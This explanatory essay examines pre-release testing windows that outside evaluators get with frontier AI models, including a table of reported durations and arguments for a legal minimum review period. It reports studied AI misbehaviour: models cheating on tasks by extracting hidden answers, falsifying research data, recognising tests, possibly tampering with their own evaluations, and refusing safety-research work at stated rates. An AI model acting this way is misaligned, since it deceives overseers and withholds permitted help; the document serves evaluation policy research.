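# How long outside evaluators need to test AI models before release, and what a minimum review period should look like

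## What a pre-release testing window is

A pre-release testing window is the time between an outside evaluator's first usable access to a frontier model and the model's release. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model near the limit of what such systems can currently do. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test each new one before release, and they often let a few outside organisations test it too. These outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or at guiding someone through work with a pathogen, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who run the model. The window has lasted anywhere from three working days to months, and few binding rules fix its length.

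A developer that checks only its own work has a conflict of interest. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives this as one reason to bring in outside evaluators, along with their wider range of expertise, but acknowledges that reliable tests are hard to build. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a model's abilities and weaknesses, and says the science is too young to certify a model as safe.

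### Who the evaluators are

The best-known private evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. It wants to know whether developers are on track to lose control of these agents. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but they do give it large amounts of free model time. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. SecureBio works on biological risk, and outside evaluators have used its Virology Capabilities Test, among other benchmarks, to test OpenAI's models.

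The UK and US governments also have testing bodies, which can draw on national-security knowledge that private groups lack. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests whether models can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whether they can act without human oversight, and whether developers' safeguards have weaknesses. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the commerce secretary created CAISI, and Congress had not yet put it into law.

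Almost all of this testing happens because developers agree to it. An unreleased model sits on its developer's servers, and outsiders cannot use it until the developer gives them access. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past evaluations and marks each as a partnership or as done without company involvement. All the evaluations done without company involvement were of models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights anyone could download.

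American policy has so far left that arrangement unchanged. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for government access to some frontier models and explicitly does not create mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory independent audits. By November, Democrats were preparing bills to require independent testing, according to a Reuters report carried in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills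 on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

An evaluator can also lose access for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. METR dates its partnership evaluation of Opus 5.5 to release day, so it evidently had a testing window for that model, while UK AISI reportedly had none. The administration had dropped its objection by mid-October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), so developers are free to share models with UK AISI but are not obliged to.

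Evaluators may need a developer's consent to publish as well as to test. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require outside assessors to submit publications for written approval. In a June 2026 note on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported that it had changed none of its conclusions at OpenAI's request, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block some of them, and it warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. METR (2026) also puts the schedule of an evaluation of a nonpublic model, and even the developer's name, at its most restricted level of confidentiality, so outsiders learn the length of a testing window only when someone chooses to disclose it.

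### The parts of a window

The time between first access and release has to cover setup, testing, analysis, reporting to the developer, and anything the developer does in response. A late start on any of these leaves less time for the rest.

The testing window starts when the evaluator has a working connection to the model. That model is often a checkpoint, a version saved during training, and it may differ from the version the developer eventually releases. Early access therefore gives evaluators more time, but their results may not apply to the released model. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models to gain time, but it regards how similar a proxy must be as an open question.

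Setting up means connecting the model to the evaluator's harness, the software that supplies a model's instructions, tools, memory and retries. Evaluators can do some of the work beforehand. UK AISI, for example, designs its experiments and drafts the structure of its report before it starts working with the model. Elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get a model to show its full ability, has to wait until the evaluator has the model, because the right prompts and tools depend on it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier steps and kept the relevant details in view. An evaluator who ran the same exercises without that feature would have underestimated the model's ability.

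The testing itself ranges from automated question sets, which run quickly, to slower work such as experts probing the model by hand and studies of how much it helps real people. Evaluators then have to interpret the scores, which can take more judgement than readers of the final report would guess. For example, METR tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted the same attempts as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement, and it could discover the problem only by examining how the model had earned its scores.

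The last two parts are the easiest to cut short. The evaluator has to write up its findings and send them to the developer, who then needs time to strengthen a safeguard, retrain the model or delay the launch. A warning that arrives on the morning of the launch can still go into the published safety documentation, but it leaves almost no time to change the model.

Suppose an evaluator gets access on a Thursday morning, seven days before launch. The staff spend Thursday connecting the harness and fixing errors. On Friday they work on elicitation and start the automated tests, which run over the weekend if nothing breaks. They read transcripts and discard the spoiled runs on Monday, write the report on Tuesday, and give it to the developer to read on Wednesday. The model is released on Thursday. Perhaps three of the seven days go to testing, including the weekend, and the schedule leaves no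 time to repeat a failed run or investigate a surprising result.

That schedule is, if anything, generous. Before February 2025, UK AISI estimated that its lightest automated tests took a few days to run, but one to two weeks from start to finish, including quality checks and reporting. Seven days is the low end of that range, even for these tests. Yet Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

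### A worked example: GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025, and METR published its evaluation the same day. METR appears to have received its first checkpoint on Thursday 10 July and to have given OpenAI preliminary results on Friday 1 August. Those two dates are less certain than the release date because METR's list of evaluations includes only the 7 August date, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the work but doesn't include the dates of access.

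On these dates METR had access for 28 calendar days, or 20 business days, the same as the figure in the EU's code of practice for most evaluations. The preliminary results came 22 days after the first checkpoint, so METR had about three weeks for setup, testing and a first analysis. OpenAI then had six days between the results, which came on a Friday, and the release. Only three of those were full working days, Monday to Wednesday. Describing this window as "four weeks of access" would be accurate but would leave out how little time there was between results and release.

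METR used part of its testing time to have an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. The review suggested that it probably was not, but also turned up many cases of cheating. OpenAI also arranged outside tests of scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, and those evaluators had their own testing windows. Because each evaluator has a separate window, a rule that sets a review period has to specify which evaluator's window it covers.

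### Minimum periods and time limits

Rules about the length of review take two forms, which are easy to confuse because both specify a number of days. A minimum period bars release until evaluators have had a set time to test the model. A time limit caps how long the review can last, after which the developer may release the model.

Suppose a developer gives evaluators access on 1 June and wants to launch on 8 June, but the evaluators need 40 days. Under a rule of "at least 30 days", the developer cannot launch before 1 July. That is still ten days short of what the evaluators need, though the rule permits a longer review. Under a rule of "at most 30 days", the developer can launch on 8 June if review is voluntary, which gives the evaluators a week. If review is compulsory, the evaluators can continue past 8 June, but the developer may launch on 1 July even if they haven't finished.

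A 30-day minimum secures time for the evaluator, but if the work needs only ten days, a finished model waits until 1 July for no safety benefit. A 30-day limit secures a launch date for the developer and would allow release on 11 June in the same case.

Executive Order 14409 envisages government access "for a period of up to 30 days". The period ends when the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would be within its terms.

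When a developer must wait for a reviewer before releasing a model, a time limit usually works through deemed permission, which lets the developer release the model if the reviewer misses the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found such a clause in a proposed framework that would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI ran past the deadline. The institute objected that this requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry out evaluations. An understaffed agency would miss deadlines, and each missed deadline would allow a release without a completed evaluation.

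### Length of access and depth of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish the time evaluators get from how much of the model they can reach and how much the developer tells them about it. With black-box access, the most limited kind, an evaluator types in questions and reads the answers. Deeper access may include retraining the model on chosen data or inspecting its internal workings. The developer may share information about the training data, the safeguards or its own test results.

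These three can compensate for one another only to a degree. An evaluator who can see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word needs fewer repeated samples for the same statistical confidence, so deeper access saves some time. But a team with four days to read a long set of technical documents will get little use from them. Some things, such as hidden triggers that switch a model into harmful behaviour, stay hard to find from outside however long the window lasts. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the three are not really substitutes. A shortage of any one raises the risk of a false negative, a test result that misses a dangerous capability or behaviour the model has.

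Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows what deeper access can add. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might cause its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release, then checked whether it would deliberately score low. It didn't, and almost all its answers were correct. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of these samples it found clear signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognised it was being tested. It found none in the comparison runs. A model that recognises a test may behave differently because of it, so the good behaviour Apollo saw became weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Without access to the reasoning, extra weeks of testing would mostly have produced more correct answers.

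## How long outside evaluators have had, 2023 to 2026

Since late 2024, outside evaluators whose testing time is public have usually had between three days and three weeks with a new model. METR had four weeks with GPT-5, the longest time reported in that period. These figures come from evaluators' reports and from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models.

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a post on Substack, collected the stated times up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The entries on how UK AISI and Apollo tested Opus 4.6 agree with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. But the post also credits to "Stein et al." a sentence that appears in a footnote by Charnock and colleagues, so it may contain other slips. The rows below that give miclchen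 as their source are second-hand quotations, and miclchen advises readers to check the originals. The latest stated length, three days, comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, is the source for the one case of no access at all.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Stated time | What the figure measures | Source |
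|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About 7 months | Start of recruitment to release | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" | Access to a checkpoint | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months | Start of testing to release | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to end of testing | miclchen |
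| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Most of the work | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | Length of the work | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | 1 week | Access | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 28 days | First checkpoint to release | miclchen |
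| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | First access to release | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Length of the evaluation | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing time | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | Testing period, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Testing time | Anthropic |
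| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | At most 12 days | First checkpoint to release | Anthropic; release date from miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Testing period | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Testing time | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | Testing time | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, reported September 2026 | UK AISI | None | Access before release | Ticong |

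The table leaves out Microsoft's red team, which spent several weeks attacking GPT-5, because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor.

The fourth column is there because the length of a test depends on how it is counted. METR got o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and stopped testing on 9 September, and OpenAI released the model on 12 September. METR therefore had six days of testing, but nine days passed between access and release. METR had the smaller o1-mini from 28 August, so the figures for that model are 12 and 15 days. For o3, OpenAI said METR's work lasted 15 days, while METR said three weeks. Three weeks contain 15 working days, so both could be describing the same period, but a reader who took OpenAI's figure as calendar days would think METR had about a week less.

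The length of a testing window can be reported differently even when its start and end dates are known. UK AISI got Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before the launch. Charnock and colleagues call this "less than a week" in one place and one week in another. Either is fair, since the evaluators could hardly have used all of the first and last days. According to miclchen, Anthropic acknowledged that it had given fairly short notice and needed a very rapid turnaround.

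### From six months to days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). They were describing the time given to both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups.

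GPT-4 had six months of testing. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One person testing for the company at the time called this "reckless". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that sources attributed the rush to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

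The complaints also covered how OpenAI tested its models. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse with fine-tuned models, which are copies given extra training on specialised data. These tests measure how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, and they require custom datasets and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. In the safety report for o3-mini, for example, the fine-tuning result was for GPT-4o. A former technical employee also said OpenAI's habit of testing checkpoints and then releasing a later version was bad practice.

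OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. On fine-tuning, OpenAI said that no standard required it, and that the company followed best practice and documented what it did. In the reply as reported by The Decoder and City AM, OpenAI did not deny that testing had become much shorter.

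The report is good evidence that some people testing o3 had only days. It is weaker evidence of how far the time for outside evaluators had fallen, because the six months for GPT-4 and the days for o3 probably measure different things. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the launch, but it never stated how long any one of them had the model. Some could have joined the six-month programme late and tested the model only briefly. Nor did every tester get less time with o3. METR had at least 15 days, about twice what it had with GPT-4.5 two months before.

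### Claude Opus 4.6

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, UK AISI tested an early snapshot for three working days. Apollo received two checkpoints but declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic published both outcomes in the system card, in wording the evaluators supplied or endorsed.

UK AISI used its days of testing on the narrow question of whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research if a company used it internally as a research assistant. It found no sabotage. It also found that Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, down from 62% and 60% for its predecessors Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. UK AISI later confirmed that these conclusions, drawn from a snapshot, seemed to hold for the final model.

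The results on evaluation awareness are harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 mentioned that it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But when UK AISI showed the models pairs of conversations and asked which was the test, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 72% for Opus 4.5. UK AISI listed this combination of better recognition and fewer mentions among the limits of its findings, along with the small number of scenarios and the chance that a model would commit sabotage only very rarely.

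Apollo ran into the same problem and went further, telling readers to treat its testing as no evidence either way about the model's alignment. It got its first checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January. Seven full working days fell between that Monday and the launch, and miclchen reports that Apollo indicated it had less time than the dates suggest. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo judged that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop.

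Apollo's statement shows that it thought the experiments it needed were too long for this evaluation, and that the launch went ahead without them. Apollo doesn't mention a request for more time or a refusal, so the statement doesn't show that Anthropic refused to wait. UK AISI could report something after three days because it had brought an existing set of tasks and a limited question, whereas Apollo's existing tests had stopped being informative and it would have had to build new ones.

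Anthropic's own staff were short of time too. The company reports that they used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the evaluation software and analyse results "under time pressure". It thought the risk small for this model, but warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and that a misaligned model could then tamper with the tests meant to catch it. The same document describes the safety evaluation as the most comprehensive Anthropic had attempted, but a developer can test more than ever in-house and still give outsiders only a few days.

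In March, after the launch, METR published a further outside check, *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), which assessed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. One claim it reviewed was that Anthropic's alignment assessment, which drew partly on external testing, had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Apollo had already said that its work shouldn't count towards such a claim, so UK AISI's three days of testing were the main outside test of alignment before release.

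### Testing on a shared connection

In July 2026, some testers said they got far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They also said that limited access restricts what they can do in the time they have. Developers often give evaluators a single connection to the model, which they share with other testers and which caps the number of requests. The testers soon reach the cap and can't run large or thorough evaluations before launch.

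If the connection can handle 3,000 test runs a day and three evaluators share it equally, each gets 1,000 runs a day, or 7,000 in a week. An evaluator with the connection to itself could do 7,000 runs in less than two and a half days. If a developer doubled the testing window but halved evaluators' share of the connection, they would be no better off.

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that the short windows and limited access both arise because companies let evaluators in voluntarily, and "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator in that position will hesitate to demand another week or to complain in public about the last one. The same pressure also limits the evidence, since Axios doesn't name the testers who reported shorter windows or the models they were testing. Their accounts show that some experienced people see testing time shrinking, but not by how much.

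The limits on outside access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, are public. Apollo had three days with a near-final version, and on two of them it could send requests at high volume and read the model's reasoning. In that time, Apollo ran one simulated research task 10,000 times, and the model falsified data in 17 of those runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo ran the task another 20,000 times with instructions that spelled out the harm false data would cause, and found no falsified data.

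Fast access let Apollo collect tens of thousands of results in three days, but Apollo told readers not to rely on the low rates. Astra's output included remarks about being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo wrote that, given these remarks and the "limited evaluation window", the results were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

### What the public figures leave out

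Many tests have no published length. OpenAI describes the work of several outside evaluators on GPT-6 Astra, including UK AISI's alignment tests, SecureBio's biology tests and Irregular's hacking tests, but gives a duration only for Apollo's. METR can treat the schedule of an evaluation as confidential. It is hard to guess whether the published figures skew short or long, because an evaluator given three days has a reason to publish that as a warning about its results, and a developer that allowed two months has a reason to publish that too.

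Cases in which an evaluator got no access are the most likely to go unreported, since a developer has little reason to list the evaluators it turned away. One such case, involving Claude Mythos 5.1, became public because people familiar with the matter talked to the Financial Times. Weeks before that model's launch, UK AISI had reported that agents in its cyber tests took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by the model's predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic then declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong reports. METR did test Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic, so not every outside evaluator was refused access.

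Evaluators also often test a different version of the model from the one released. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly over 20 business days, so it matters which version starts the count. Counting from the first checkpoint, as in GPT-5's 28 days, gives the longest review period. In most cases the period would be much shorter if counted from the final version, but developers rarely publish the date needed to calculate it.

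The safeguards around a model can change later still. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards across the board. OpenAI then revised the safeguards and said that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity attack. UK AISI couldn't verify that version itself, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so it had no useful time with the safeguards that OpenAI shipped.

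The number of days also does not show how much work evaluators did. Ten people working for three days do more than two people working for a week, and the published figures do not include staff numbers. Charnock and colleagues have to assume constant staffing to treat a longer period as more expert hours.

### Whether windows are getting shorter

The times stated in the table fall from months in 2023 to days in 2026. Most of that fall comes between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1-preview four months later, when the figures change from the length of a whole red-teaming programme to the time one organisation spent on one model. The early figures therefore give little indication of how long any single evaluator had.

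Following the same evaluator from model to model is a better test. METR spent six days on o1-preview, about a week each on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, and two to three weeks on o3. It then spent three weeks on GPT-5 and two on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its testing time grew for most of a year, including the months just after the Financial Times report, and then fell slightly. Charnock and colleagues, writing in January 2026, also noticed that some recent evaluations had longer periods, while in others evaluators still had only days.

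UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models, by contrast, got shorter. It had seven days with Sonnet 4.5, eight with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6, then reportedly none before release with Mythos 5.1 and later Opus 5.5. The apparent steep decline depends largely on the last two cases, which were decisions about whether to give access at all, and the White House had reportedly asked for the delay for Opus 5.5. That leaves three points, one of which measures access and the others testing time. Apollo's record is too sparse to establish a trend. It had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5, an uncertain period with Opus 4.6 and three days with GPT-6 Astra.

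A general decline in the time each evaluator gets is plausible but unproven. What testers told Axios makes it more plausible, as do the two three-day tests of 2026, which are shorter than any stated length from 2024 or 2025. There is firmer support for the narrower claim that, of all the stated times since September 2024, only METR's window for GPT-5 reached the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, and most of the others were less than half as long.

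## The case for a fixed minimum period

A developer can give evaluators four weeks without any rule, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The case for a fixed minimum therefore has to explain why developers will usually allow less, and why the extra time is worth having. It rests on five premises:

1. Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill cannot insist on enough time.
2. Competition pushes each developer to shorten testing, even if all of them would prefer longer tests.
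3. Short tests miss dangers that longer tests would find.
4. Findings protect people at launch only if the developer still has time to act on them.
5. A known minimum lets evaluators plan their staff and computing power.

If all five premises are true, the law should set one minimum review period for every developer. Some premises are stronger than others, and the argument depends least on the one about planning.

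### Evaluators who depend on goodwill

Evaluators who test by invitation have to stay on good terms with the companies, as a former METR researcher told Axios. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. In the twelve African evaluation projects it covers, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access had at most partial independence. Those projects were not pre-release tests of frontier models, so they support the point about dependence but not any particular number of days.

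An invited evaluator may be able to demand very little, as METR's early work shows. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked readers not to describe its work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, without the access a proper evaluation needs, and with no formal expectation that its results would inform release decisions.

Evaluators arguably have some bargaining power, because developers want their findings in the system card, but that power is limited. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published that fact but launched the model anyway. A developer can also look for a less demanding evaluator, which Anthropic (2026) calls "evaluator shopping" in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments. An evaluator that insists on four weeks may lose the work to another that accepts one. A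 legal minimum would at least stop evaluators from undercutting each other on time.

A harder objection is that, as long as outside testing is voluntary, a minimum could leave evaluators worse off, since a developer that must wait four weeks after letting an evaluator in may choose not to let any in. Developers do sometimes refuse, as Anthropic did when it would not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1. I think this objection succeeds against a minimum on its own, so the rule has to come with a duty to engage an outside evaluator.

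### Competition and a common minimum

The competition argument is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose two developers each choose either one week or four weeks of outside testing. Each values the outcome at 3 if both take four weeks and at 2 if both take one. If only one developer takes four weeks, it values the outcome at 1, while its rival gets a head start and values the outcome at 4.

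A developer does better with one week of testing whether its rival takes four weeks (a payoff of 4 instead of 3) or one week (2 instead of 1). Both therefore take one week and get 2, although both would get 3 if they each took four weeks. A rule that removes the one-week option gives them both 3. It also has little effect on the race itself. If one company finishes its model ten days before the other and both then wait four weeks, the first still launches ten days ahead.

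These payoffs are assumptions. People familiar with OpenAI's testing blamed competition for the rush in 2025, which fits the idea that rivals' launches shorten testing. It is less clear whether developers would prefer longer outside tests if their rivals did the same. Anthropic's framework would oblige all large developers to engage outside evaluators, as one would expect from a company that wants more testing but is afraid to act alone. Yet four months before publishing it, Anthropic gave UK AISI only three working days with Opus 4.6. Competition may explain the short window, or Anthropic may not value long ones very much.

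If developers are in fact happy with short tests, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and for them a minimum is only a delay. There is still a case for a rule, because much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on people outside the company, who have no say in the launch date. A developer that weighs only its own losses will therefore test too little, even if it has no competitors.

The argument depends on the minimum applying widely. If it binds only some competing companies, the others gain the head start it was meant to remove.

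### What a short test misses

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can use existing benchmarks, basic prompting and red-teaming, but will often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. They usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build software around the model or repeat failed runs. With 20 business days or more, they can do these things and also sample the model's answers more often to get more precise statistics. More time also reduces false positives, in which an evaluator overestimates what a model can do. This helps developers too, who have good reason to want such errors corrected before they appear in a report.

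Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, and an evaluator can make 1,000 runs a day. The chance of missing the behaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, which is about 50% after a week (7,000 runs) and about 6% after four weeks (28,000 runs).

But the evaluator in this example could get the same result in a week with four times as many runs a day. Apollo made 30,000 runs of a single task in three days with GPT-6 Astra because it had a fast connection, so an evaluator that needs more runs may not need more time. The better argument for a minimum period is that inventing a test takes time even with a fast connection. More runs of its existing tests would not have helped Apollo with Opus 4.6, for example. So the premise is strongest for models that need new tests, and weakest for a routine check with a tool that already works.

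Charnock and colleagues base their contrast on existing literature, public evaluation reports and discussions with experts, so it is a reasonable expert judgement and not a measurement of how much more a longer period would catch. For example, they cite METR's account of its o3 evaluation and government testers' work on o1, and in both cases the evaluators were describing their own constraints. They did not run an experiment, which would give comparable teams the same model for one week and for four, then count what each team found.

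### Time to act on the findings

When a warning comes late, a developer can do little except delay the release or release the model as it is, and delay is hard once customers and staff expect a launch. With a minimum period, the developer knows from the start that it can't release before a certain date. If a warning arrives early enough in that period, the developer can respond without delaying the launch.

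Fixing a model after release can only partly replace testing it beforehand. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten a filter, limit who may use the model or withdraw it. These measures work well against some dangers, particularly those that take time to turn into harm. They fail for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Even on a company's own servers, somebody may misuse the model before the fix arrives.

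A minimum period also doesn't make the developer act on what the evaluators find. The developer could release the model unchanged on the first permitted day, or the evaluators could test for the whole period and report on the last day. This premise supports the rule only if some of the period remains after the evaluators report.

### Planning staff and compute

An evaluator that knows it will have at least 20 business days can use its staff better. Suppose two developers submit models on the same day. If each allows five business days, the evaluator has to split its team or turn one developer down. If each allows 20, the whole team can spend ten days on one model and then ten on the other. Charnock and colleagues add that developers and evaluators who follow common standards would spend less time negotiating terms.

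However, a developer and an evaluator can also agree on the length in advance without a law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with evaluators who examine a developer's systems and practices, leaves length and timing for the two sides to decide before the work begins. Such an agreement helps the evaluator plan that evaluation, but a legal minimum would help more with next year's hiring, because the evaluator could estimate its workload before signing anything. In either case, the evaluator would still not know when the model will arrive, and a small team might find two months' notice of a one-week test more useful than a four-week test that starts tomorrow.

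### The EU's 20 business days

None of these premises establishes how long the minimum period should be. The most prominent figure, 20 business days, comes from the EU. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out one way to comply.

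Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its code for AI models, suggests "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most kinds of risk and test. Under the appendix, evaluation teams must have time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results, as appropriate for the risk, the method and how new the method is.

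The obligation is to provide time that suits the case, and 20 business days is an example of enough time. A developer could defend a shorter period for an established test, and a new method might need longer. Appendix 3.4 gives no calculation for the number. Its list of tasks ends with analysis, so the 20 days include no time for the developer to respond. Even the GPT-5 review may have fallen slightly short of that standard, since METR appears to have received the first checkpoint about 16 business days before it gave OpenAI its preliminary results.

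The code's flexible wording partly addresses the objection that one number cannot suit every model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include frontier developers, favours outside assessments that are "fit-for-purpose", which the code allows. But under flexible wording, an evaluator who gets ten days cannot simply show that a rule was broken.

Appendix 3.4 covers evaluation teams in general, and Appendix 3.5 extends it to outsiders by requiring that independent evaluators get adequate time "pursuant to Appendix 3.4". The figure therefore applies to both. Outside evaluation is itself compulsory for companies that follow the code, with two exceptions:

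- **A similarly safe or safer model.** The developer may skip outside testing for a given risk if the new model creates no materially different way for the harm to occur, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a suitable reference model, and has no known differences that would materially raise the risk. It may disregard small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
- **No qualified evaluator.** The developer may proceed without one if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

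The first exception should rarely help a developer whose new model is clearly more capable than its last, at least for the risks that the new abilities affect. The 20 business days in the second exception apply to the search, not to the testing.

Under the code published by the European Commission (2025), the developer must complete the full risk assessment before it puts the model on the EU market, and it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it must take measures to reduce them and assess the model again. The developer makes that judgement itself, and an outside evaluator who wants another week has no power under the code to stop the launch.

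### Who follows the code, and what the Commission can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, but they can demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

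That is a gap in the competition argument as it applies to Europe, though perhaps not a large one. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations, and most of the best-known Western ones have signed. A bigger gap may be that a developer could release a model elsewhere first and finish the European assessment later. Evaluators would then get their 20 days, but most of the world would already have the model.

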